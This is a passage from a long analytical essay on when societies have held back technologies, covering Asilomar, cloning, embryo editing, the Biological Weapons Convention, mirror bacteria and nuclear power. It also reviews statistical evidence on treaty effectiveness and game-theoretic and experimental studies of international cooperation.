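The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to risk. Researchers could do harmless experiments on an ordinary lab bench, but riskier ones required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The NIH turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them about three years later, as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than feared.

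The Asilomar pause was deliberate, and the guidelines that followed hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to fly to a British military laboratory to work on the human insulin gene, while its rival Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover, and won the race. But the pause itself lasted less than a year for most experiments. The scientists had always meant to use the technology, and hardly any companies yet depended on it. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a profession can stop briefly and then proceed carefully, but very little evidence that it could give up a technology permanently.

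Societies have held back human cloning for much longer. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, which means making a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. No one is known to have done it. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so a human clone is probably possible. But few people want one, and it took 277 attempts to produce Dolly. People do clone pets, for which demand is greater and the rules are looser. One American company will clone a dog for about $50,000. The comparison suggests that the norm against human cloning matters, although weak demand makes it easy to keep.

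Editing the genes of embryos is tempting because it might protect children from disease. At an international summit in 2015, scientists called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the procedure was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. His team had forged the ethics approval. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

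He Jiankui's case shows that one determined person can break a norm of this kind. The norm still had force, since he had to work in secret and lost his career. No one has publicly announced another birth from an edited embryo since, but in 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop the technique.

### A ban with a secret programme behind it

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. His advisers thought that germs were unreliable weapons, that the United States did not need them because it had nuclear bombs, and that it would be safer if poorer countries did not develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans making or keeping such weapons, and almost every country has joined it.

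The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

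The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that grows it for a vaccine. Governments tried in the 1990s to negotiate a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The American government still believes that Russia and North Korea have biological weapons programmes.

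American restraint is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Nixon's advisers did not much value the biological weapons he gave up. The Biological Weapons Convention seems to have made these weapons shameful, since no government now admits to having them, but it clearly did not make the Soviet Union hold back.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. Immune systems recognise germs partly by their shape, so they might miss it, and so might the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check.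 The researchers proposed that nobody should make mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so unless strong evidence emerged that they were safe.

Some of the people behind this appeal gave something up. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had worked towards mirror cells herself, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. But there is generally little temptation to build mirror cells. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. "Mirror bacteria are not very useful, but very dangerous," the scientist Sebastian Oehm told BBC Science Focus in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026).

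Some scientists question the danger of mirror bacteria. The biochemist David Perrin told the magazine that mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a summary of a September 2025 workshop, reports wide disagreement about the threat and too little evidence to settle it.

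Scientists who agree that mirror bacteria should not be created still disagree about where research should stop. One possible limit is the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that makes a cell's proteins. It might make a mirror cell feasible, but it could also make useful drugs much cheaper to produce. Oehm argues for stopping well short of the bacterium, because if the limit were set at the last step, even a small breach would put the world at risk.

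In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that prevention has to succeed before the first mirror organism exists, because it might be impossible to contain afterwards. They want the United States to promise never to make one, even if it suspects that another country is trying, and to work openly with China. That promise would have been much harder to make about nuclear weapons, because they give their owner power over others, while a mirror bacterium that spread would threaten its makers too.

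By July 2026 no group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism, although Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have named a mirror cell as a goal. Experts quoted by BBC Science Focus thought building one would take another 10 to 30 years. The appeal passes the aim test, but nobody will be able to judge for decades whether it changed the outcome.

### What held these technologies back

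Scientists have the most influence when a technology is young, because a few journals, funders and well-known researchers largely decide what people work on. The taboo on geoengineering held for decades in a small field, until one eminent scientist broke it. Such norms also need people who can detect and punish breaches. Chinese courts could punish He Jiankui, but scientists abroad could do nothing about Soviet colleagues whose government employed them and hid their work.

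Ethics boards and regulators hold back technologies partly because people blame them more for deaths that follow an approval than for deaths caused by delay. Suppose a board must decide on a challenge trial with 100 young volunteers, each with a 1 in 250,000 risk of dying, the figure the British researchers used. The chance that anyone dies is about 1 in 2,500. Suppose also that the trial has a 1 per cent chance of bringing a vaccine forward early enough to save 10,000 lives. On average it would save 100 people, far more than it would kill. But newspapers would name the board if a volunteer died, while nobody could identify the people who died because the board refused the trial. AI Impacts suggests that this asymmetry lets regulators block technologies worth billions.

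Public fears often come from particular events. The United States set up ethics boards in 1974, after newspapers revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for forty years. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Chernobyl and Fukushima. AI Impacts is unsure whether such events cause the opposition or mainly give existing opponents a good example.

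None of this ensures that societies hold back the right technologies.

### The cost of restraint: nuclear power

Protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and similar local campaigns grew into national organisations. They never persuaded the United States to ban nuclear power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Heninger reports in the nuclear power instalment of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. By 2024 only two reactors begun after 1978 had entered service.

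Heninger doesn't know whether anyone intended this result, so the American case may fail the aim test. Lack of interest also contributed, since electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and power companies cancelled many orders. Italy and Germany openly chose to abandon nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, when 94 per cent rejected a plan to bring it back. Germany decided after the Fukushima accident to close its reactors and shut the last ones in April 2023. France kept getting about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear plants, so the technology was workable.

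To estimate what the United States gave up, Heninger imagines nuclear power replacing coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. He thinks that with cheaper construction, nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per TWh, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power causes about 0.03, so the switch would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year.

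These figures fit the past better than the present. Lucas Henneman and colleagues (2023) estimated that pollution from American coal plants killed more than 43,000 people a year in the early 2000s but only about 1,600 in 2020, after many plants had closed or installed filters. Heninger finds that if nuclear power replaced natural gas instead of coal, it would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. Even so, burning coal instead of uranium for several decades probably killed a great many people.

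Germany is a cleaner example, because its government closed plants that were already running. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that shutting about half of them cost $1.6 billion a year in higher operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The closures avoided only about $0.2 billion a year in nuclear waste and accident risk. The decision passes the tests for aim, cost and counterfactual, but it seems to have been a serious mistake.

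Supporters of strict regulation reply that nuclear power has killed so few people because regulators made it safe. "It's safe because we make it safe," Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist, said in remarks published by the AI Now Institute. That is a good reason to keep licensing, but it doesn't justify every American rule, since France built its reactors for much less and has not had a major accident. But low cost doesn't prove that regulation is good. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price, and in 2013 it discovered that suppliers had faked safety certificates for parts.

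Restraint also made nuclear power less attractive over time. Early reactors, like solar panels later, became cheaper as companies built more of them. When construction slowed after about 1970, engineers had fewer new plants to learn from, costs stayed high, and investors had a commercial reason to stay away. Because past restraint caused part of today's lack of interest in nuclear power, the two are even harder to tell apart.

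Interest in nuclear power is returning. In 2025, Belgium's parliament repealed its law on closing reactors. In the United States, technology companies are among the main backers of new plants because they need electricity for their data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). The report warns that local communities may again refuse to host the plants if they bear the risks and receive few of the benefits.

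## Statistical studies of whether treaties work

Famous successes such as the ozone treaty cannot show how often efforts to change course succeed. Treaties as a group are better evidence, because governments publish their aims and lists of members before anyone can tell whether a treaty will work. Researchers can also compare many countries that joined with many that stayed out, which gives a better estimate of what would have happened without the treaty than a single case can.

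### The largest review

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a law and global health scholar at York University in Toronto, and his team published the largest review so far of statistical research on treaties. They concluded that treaties have "mostly failed to produce their intended effects", except those on trade and finance.

The method came from medicine, where reviewers gather every trial of a drug they can find, not just the famous ones. Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, set out the rules in advance. A study counted if it measured the effect of an agreement between states on health or on the conditions that shape health, which they defined broadly enough to include carbon emissions, wars and trade. They did not expect to find any randomised trials, since nobody can assign countries to treaties by lot. Hoffman reports in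 Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Only 82 of these were good enough to combine. They covered 53 treaties, as his co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

A study of child labour and a study of sulphur pollution report their results in different units. The team therefore converted every result into a Z-statistic, according to Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*:

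Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how far chance alone might have moved the estimate. Suppose a study finds that a treaty cut the share of children who work by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1. Its Z is 2, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. A treaty that cut the share by 10 points, with a standard error of 5, also scores 2. With four times as much data, the first study would have had a standard error about half as large and a Z of about 4, even though the treaty's effect was the same. The scale can therefore show whether treaties had a detectable effect, but not how large it was. The 2016 plan was to divide each effect by the normal spread among countries, which would have come closer to measuring size.

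Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number of treaties in each field.

| Field | Treaties | Treaties with enforcement | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | In the intended direction |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | None detectable |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | None detectable |

Treaties in these fields may have had effects that the studies could not detect. Poirier and Hoffman say that many of these treaties have either not worked or not had enough rigorous study. Studies also linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that nobody will punish them for breaking their promises.

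Researchers disagree even about whether trade treaties increase trade. The economist Andrew Rose reported in 2004 that members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), did not clearly trade more than other countries. Michael Tomz, Judith Goldstein and Douglas Rivers replied in 2007 that he had counted many colonies and newly independent states as outsiders, although they had the rights and duties of members. When they reclassified them, they found a large effect on trade.

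### The finding on enforcement

The review compared four features of treaty design: transparency, oversight, complaints procedures and enforcement. Enforcement means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature associated with better results. Hoffman's team concluded that new treaties without it are unlikely to be worth the effort.

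That conclusion rests on very little evidence, because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement, and both were environmental. No arms-control or human rights treaty in the data had penalties, so the comparison cannot show whether penalties would help one. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because when one country raises its tariffs, its partners can penalize it by raising theirs, without asking a court.

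Treaties among fewer than about five countries also did better than those among a hundred or more. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that countries in large meetings weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Small groups may also have easier problems, since neighbours often want the same thing.

The timing of the effects is harder to interpret. They were largest when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date the treaty took legal force. Hoffman's team thinks the negotiations themselves change how governments behave. But a government may also sign after it has already decided to change, in which case the change would have happened without the treaty.

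### The ozone and climate treaties in the data

The environmental treaties in the review include Kyoto and the 1988 Sofia Protocol, which limited nitrogen oxides from cars and power stations in Europe and North America. Down To Earth reports that neither did as well as the trade and finance treaties. The search described in the 2016 plan ended in July 2014, more than a year before the Paris Agreement, and few results of that agreement would have been measurable for years afterward.

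Hoffman and Poirier do not mention the Montreal Protocol, the most successful environmental treaty, in their public accounts. The treaty's effect is among the hardest to measure by comparing members with non-members, because almost every country joined and its trade limits were also meant to change what non-members did.

### Who joins, and for what problems

Countries choose which treaties to join, and this can make a useless treaty look effective. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, each emits 100 units of a pollutant. Old factories are closing in 40 of them, so each of these will fall to 80 units with or without a treaty. The other 60 will stay at 100. A treaty requires a 20 per cent cut, and only the 40 join, because they would meet the target anyway. Ten years later every member has complied and members emit 20 per cent less than non-members, but the treaty has not reduced any country's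 emissions.

Countries sometimes join treaties that require little change from them. According to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, Canada's labour minister reassured people that joining the Minimum Age Convention would not affect business, because Canada had virtually no child labour. India, which had a great deal, refused to join for years. Jana von Stein found in 2005 that the same pattern had misled researchers about a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund make not to restrict certain currency payments. Countries that made the promise kept it, but most of them would have done the same without it.

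The opposite error makes a useful treaty look harmful. Suppose ten countries whose fish stocks are shrinking by 10 per cent a year sign a treaty that halves the rate of decline, while ten countries with stable stocks see no need for one. If all the stocks start at 100, after ten years the members have about 60 left and the others still have 100. Someone who compares the two groups might conclude that the treaty destroyed two-fifths of the members' fish. Without it, the members would have had only about 35.

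The type of problem also affects how governments write a treaty, as Ronald Mitchell stressed in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2006). If governments add penalties only when they expect cheating, treaties with penalties will tend to deal with harder problems, and a simple comparison with other treaties will understate the effect of penalties. The comparison will overstate the effect if governments accept penalties only when they already intend to comply. Nobody knows which of these was more common among the treaties in Hoffman's review.

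Better methods can change the estimated effect of a treaty. Earlier studies had found that the 1985 Helsinki Protocol had no effect on sulphur dioxide emissions and that the Sofia Protocol had only a small effect on nitrogen oxides. A reanalysis from the London School of Economics found that these protocols, and a third on organic compounds that help form smog, caused sizeable cuts in emissions. Hoffman's average includes only five environmental treaties, so a revision like this matters a good deal.

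### High compliance and shallow promises

Countries mostly keep the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes and several political scientists concluded from this that punishment matters little. On their view, countries usually break treaties because the text is vague or they lack money and staff, and the best response is help and discussion. The way members of the ozone treaty dealt with Russia in 1995 fits this view well.

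Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, answered with a story about school orchestras. A school board member compares concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals with concerts in one that has not. She counts about as many wrong notes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments may comply so well because they only promise what is easy to do.

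Downs and colleagues therefore proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without an agreement. If a treaty cuts both tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of losing the other country's cooperation for two rounds is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. Even if one violation ended cooperation for ever, the deepest cut the two could sustain would be about 37 per cent. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 per cent.

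Their best evidence comes from arms control and trade. The SALT II treaty of 1979 let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their strategic nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, about what both had planned, so neither had much reason to cheat. The 1922 Washington naval treaty between the main sea powers required far more, and several of them broke it. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than announced. In trade, GATT approved sanctions only once in its history. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the WTO, where retaliation against a rule-breaker goes ahead unless every member objects. But in December 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked new judges, so a country that lost a case could avoid retaliation by appealing.

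Downs and colleagues also count the ozone treaty as shallow, which is fair for its first targets but not for the later ones. They acknowledge three deeper arms treaties that contained no penalties: the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, the 1990 treaty that sharply reduced conventional forces in Europe, and START, which cut the strategic warheads it covered by 40 per cent in the 1990s. They reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing and would have behaved differently anyway. They may be right, but a theory is hard to test if its exceptions can be explained away like this. I think their main point still holds, that a high compliance rate doesn't show whether a treaty had any effect unless someone also estimates what its members would have done without it.

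### Human rights treaties and stricter monitors

The political scientist Beth Simmons acknowledged the selection problem but still found effects. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) she argued that human rights treaties work mainly through a country's own citizens, who can cite them in court and in campaigns. Stable democracies had little to change, and people in stable dictatorships could not sue or protest safely. She found the effects in countries that were partly democratic or in transition, where torture, for example, became less common after ratification of the UN Convention against Torture.

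An average over all countries can hide such a pattern. If ratification cuts torture by 20 per cent in 30 countries and has no effect in 70 others, the average cut is 6 per cent, which a study could easily miss.

Christopher Fariss raised a different problem in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014). Most statistical studies of torture and killing rely on scores taken from the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Over the decades, these monitors have looked harder, reached more places and classed more acts as abuse. Suppose a government tortures 100 people in one year and monitors learn of 20. Twenty years later it tortures 60 and monitors learn of 30. Reported torture has risen by half, while actual torture has fallen by 40%. If the country joined a treaty in between, the treaty will seem to have increased torture.

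Fariss adjusted for this with a statistical model. He found that governments had come to treat people better on average. He also found that governments that had ratified the torture convention treated people better than those that had not, whereas earlier research had found the reverse. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that his model gives most weight to rare mass killings and little to common abuses such as torture. The model showed the same improvement when they replaced the data on common abuses with random numbers, but no improvement when they weighted every kind of abuse equally.

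Reporting standards have clearly become stricter, though nobody has settled how much that affects the results. Part of the Hoffman review's bad result for the children's convention comes from lower Amnesty scores, so I would not read that part as evidence of harm. Stricter reporting does not explain the reported rise in child labour.

### Environmental agreements that experts scored

Other researchers asked specialists to score environmental regimes, meaning treaties together with the rules and meetings that grow up around them. Specialists can account for factors that a dataset leaves out, such as a recession that cut pollution regardless of the treaty. Miles and colleagues (2002), in *Environmental regime effectiveness*, compared fourteen regimes this way. They judged the ozone regime effective, along with those that ended waste dumping in the North Sea and managed Pacific tuna. They judged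 the whaling and endangered-species regimes ineffective.

Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz proposed a formula in 2000 for scores of this kind:

score = (emissions without the treaty − actual emissions) ÷ (emissions without the treaty − ideal emissions)

Suppose countries would have emitted 100 units without a treaty, the best outcome for all of them together would be 40, and they actually emit 85. The treaty has cut emissions by 15 of a possible 60 units, so its score is 0.25. If its limit was 90, every member could have complied fully even though the treaty achieved only a quarter of the possible reduction.

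Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, compared the results from Miles's project with those from a second database of 23 regimes. They found that regimes make a difference, which depends on factors such as the distribution of power among members and how well people understand the problem. *Effectiveness*, a more recent handbook chapter, also reports that most of the regimes researchers have studied had some effect, though that is much less than solving the problem.

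These findings are more positive than Hoffman's, partly because the experts asked an easier question, in which an effect too small to stand out statistically can still count as a difference. The experts also had to estimate what would have happened without the treaty, and people who spend years studying a treaty may overrate it. The cases were not a random sample either. Mitchell's database lists more than 3,000 environmental agreements, and researchers have scored only a few dozen, mostly prominent ones.

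### What the base rate is a rate of

The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and the Hoffman review combined evidence on 53. It could include a treaty only if governments had agreed on it, countries had joined at different times or not at all, and someone had measured the results well. Proposals that never became treaties, such as the Baruch Plan, are missing, so the review would tend to overstate how often attempts to reach and carry out an agreement succeed. It also leaves out national policies such as Germany's solar subsidies, campaigns such as smallpox eradication, and voluntary pauses like the one before Asilomar.

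The review measures whether treaty members changed in the intended direction by a detectable amount. This is close to the counterfactual test, but it ignores how much members gave up and whether the change lasted, so even for treaties the review does not measure deliberate course correction. Some of the treaties that seem to have failed required no real sacrifice from their members, so they were hardly attempts to change course.

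The review supports a reasonable first guess that an ordinary treaty, with many members, no penalties and no connection to trade, will probably change little that anyone can detect. Someone who expects more from a particular treaty should be able to say what makes it different. The ozone treaty, for example, had trade limits and a fund for poorer countries, among other things. The review gives almost no guidance on a small treaty with strong penalties between rival military powers, because its data contain no such treaty.

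## Game theory and laboratory experiments on cooperation

Past treaties are a poor guide to kinds of agreement that governments have never tried. Economists can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out which agreements would give members a reason to stay. Experiments with volunteers can then test whether people behave as the theory assumes.

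### Why only five countries sign

The economist Scott Barrett set out the standard theory of self-enforcing treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and a simpler version in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). Suppose 100 identical countries can each make a cut in pollution. A cut costs the country that makes it 4.5 units and benefits every country, including that one, by 1 unit.

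A country that cuts gives up 4.5 and gets back 1, a net loss of 3.5, however many others cut. If countries act separately, none cuts and each gets nothing. If all 100 cut, each would give up 4.5 and get 100, a net gain of 95.5.

Barrett then lets countries sign a treaty. He assumes that members choose whatever is best for them as a group and keep their promises. If *k* members cut, each gains *k* − 4.5, so four members would agree to do nothing because cutting would lose them 0.5 each, while five would cut and gain 0.5 each.

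| Members | Gain to each member | What a member would get if it left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 19 |
| 100 | 95.5 | 99 |

No country leaves the treaty of five, because the other four would then stop cutting and the leaver would lose its 0.5. If a country leaves a treaty of six, the other five keep cutting because they still gain from it, so the leaver gets 5 without cutting instead of 1.5. Larger treaties shrink for the same reason until five members remain. No outsider joins those five, because it already gets 5 and would get only 1.5 as the sixth member. Economists call a treaty internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining, and *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) still uses these two tests. In this example only the treaty of five passes both. The world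 gains 477.5 units out of a possible 9,550, or 5 per cent.

The number of countries that sign is the smallest whole number above the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to one country. If a cut cost 99.5 instead of 4.5, all 100 countries would sign, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concluded that a treaty among all countries can be self-enforcing only when they have little to gain from it.

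Countries deal with each other year after year, so they can threaten to retaliate, but the threat may not be credible. Suppose all 100 agree to cut every year, and to stop for good if anyone breaks the agreement. If they all believed this threat, no country would gain by breaking the agreement. But to carry it out, each of the other 99 would have to give up 94.5 a year. They would do better to negotiate again, and everyone can foresee that.

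A milder threat is to make the offender cut alone for a year while the others pause. Each of the others gets 1 that year. In a treaty of 100, each would get 95.5 by forgiving the offender at once, so they would forgive. In a treaty of five, forgiving brings each only 0.5, so they would punish. In a treaty of six it brings 1.5, so they would forgive, and the largest treaty this threat can sustain is again five.

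This result bears on the argument between the Chayeses and Downs about whether treaties need penalties. Barrett's first model assumes, in the Chayeses' favor, that every country keeps its promises, yet 95 countries still stay out. Penalties for members who cheat would not bring them in. In June 1998, six months after the Kyoto conference, Barrett noted that the Kyoto Protocol did nothing to deter countries from staying out, as the United States later did.

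Other economists have found conditions under which larger treaties survive. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, pointed out that the pessimistic consensus rested on particular formulas for costs and benefits. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, found that a small treaty can grow large over time if members cooperate only partly. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, added that a government may sign a treaty to bind its successors, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. This works only if successors find it hard to leave, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice.

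### What changes the result

The simplest escape is for a country to gain more from its own cut than the cut costs. If a cut cost 0.9, every country would cut without a treaty. Barrett argues that the ozone treaty was close to this case, because every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no other did. The European Community's resistance to deep cuts in 1987 suggests that the incentives were less clear at the time.

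A known danger threshold also changes the example. Suppose a disaster that costs every country 50 will strike unless at least 80 countries cut. If 79 others are cutting, the next country pays 4.5 and avoids a loss of 50, so it cuts as well. Eighty countries can therefore keep the agreement without the threat of punishment. But if hardly anyone else is cutting, a single cut prevents nothing and still loses 3.5, so it is also stable for nobody to cut. Countries therefore need to agree on which 80 will cut, and each of the 80 must trust the other 79 to do so.

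Members can also limit trade with outsiders, as they did under the ozone treaty. Suppose trade between any two countries is worth 0.1 to each of them, and members stop trading with non-members. When 80 other countries are members, an outsider gets 80 from their cuts and loses 8 in trade, leaving 72. If it joins, it gets 81, spends 4.5 on its own cuts and loses 1.9 in trade with the remaining outsiders, leaving 74.6, so it joins. When only 20 others are members, it gets 18 outside and 8.6 inside, so it stays out. The tipping point is 67 members. The threat to stop trading is also easier to believe than a threat to stop cutting, because each member loses only 0.1 by refusing to trade with one outsider.

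Side payments help most when countries differ. Suppose one rich country gains 6 from every cut, wherever it happens, while each of the others gains 0.5. The rich country cuts in its own interest. Any other country would lose a net 4 by cutting, so the rich one can pay it slightly more than 4 to cut and still come out nearly 2 ahead. Among identical countries, payments work only if the payers have bound themselves to pay, since each would rather let the others do it. Without payments, differences between countries help little. According to the review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Pavlova and de Zeeuw found in 2013 that such differences produce large stable treaties only by including countries that contribute little.

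### Best effort, weakest link and summed effort

A public good is something people enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods mainly by how different countries' efforts combine.

- For a best-effort good, only the largest effort counts, so the result is 9.
- For a weakest-link good, only the smallest counts, so the result is 2.
- For a summed-effort good, the efforts add up to 16.

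Deflecting an asteroid is a best-effort good. In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett argues that a single country would do it to save itself, so the only real limit would be technical ability. Countries might still argue about who should pay. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem. Cutting greenhouse gases is a summed-effort problem, like the example of 100 countries, and offers the most room for free riding.

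The book separately discusses mutual restraint, in which states agree not to do something. Restraint often resembles a weakest-link problem like smallpox eradication, because one country that builds a weapon can undo the restraint of all the others. But a country that secretly breaks a weapons ban may gain a great deal, whereas a country gained nothing by failing to eliminate smallpox.

### Groups facing a shared loss

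In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether people would pay to avoid a shared disaster. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account without talking to the others. If the account reached €120 by the end, players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they lost it all with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

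A player who pays a fair share of €2 a round keeps €20 if the group reaches its target. If nobody pays anything, each player can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. Paying therefore leaves players better off on average only at the highest risk. None of the ten groups at the lowest risk reached the target, and only one of the ten at the middle risk did. At the highest risk, five of ten succeeded and the others narrowly failed, although success would have left each player with about five times what they could expect if nobody paid.

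Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, repeated the 90 per cent version with 30 groups at the University of Nottingham. Most groups reached the target this time, but players shared the cost very unevenly. Of the 180 players, 65 gave less than the fair share of £20. Players' first choices predicted their total contributions fairly well, and the free riders barely changed their behaviour when others gave more. The rest usually covered the gap, because losing everything would have been worse. In one group with four free riders, the other two players gave £40 and £28, so the group reached the target, but one player kept nothing while the other five kept what they had left. Groups with that many free riders usually failed.

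Another 60 groups faced smaller losses along the way. Each player lost money whenever the group was behind schedule at round 2, 4, 6 or 8. The loss was either £1 each time or a sum that rose from £1 to £16. Staying on schedule cost nothing extra, since the group needed the same £120 anyway. Yet only 21 of the 60 groups avoided every loss, and they reached the final target about as often as groups that faced no such losses. Researchers have since had AI language models play Milinski's game, as in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026).

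### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012) whether it matters what people are unsure about. In their experiment, 400 students played a game once, in groups of ten. Each had €31 and could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each player. Each player lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

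In some groups the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. This made little difference, and most of these groups still bought enough chips. In others the number of chips needed was uncertain, between 100 and 200, and cooperation collapsed.

The rules of the game explain why. When everyone knows the threshold is 150 and the group has bought 149 chips, one more chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the risk by only about 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and with the 5 cents every chip pays, the buyer gets back only 20 cents for €1. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so the players again face an ordinary collective-action problem.

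In 2014 the same two researchers narrowed the range in steps. The results, which Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, fit this arithmetic closely.

| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip | 80% |
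| 145 to 155 | about €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.80 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.55 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.20 | 0 |

Hurlstone's team then tested a more realistic version, in which the uncertainty shrinks partway through. They gave 240 people from an Australian university $40 each to play Milinski's ten-round game, with a 90 per cent loss if their group failed. When the threshold was known to be $120, nine of ten groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, three of ten groups gave at least $120. Other groups received a warning after round 5 that narrowed the range. Only four groups gave at least $120 after a warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, but seven did after a warning that it lay between $108 and $132.

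With ten groups in each version, the rise from three to seven could easily be due to chance. Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid enough in total to guarantee success, which would have taken $22 each.

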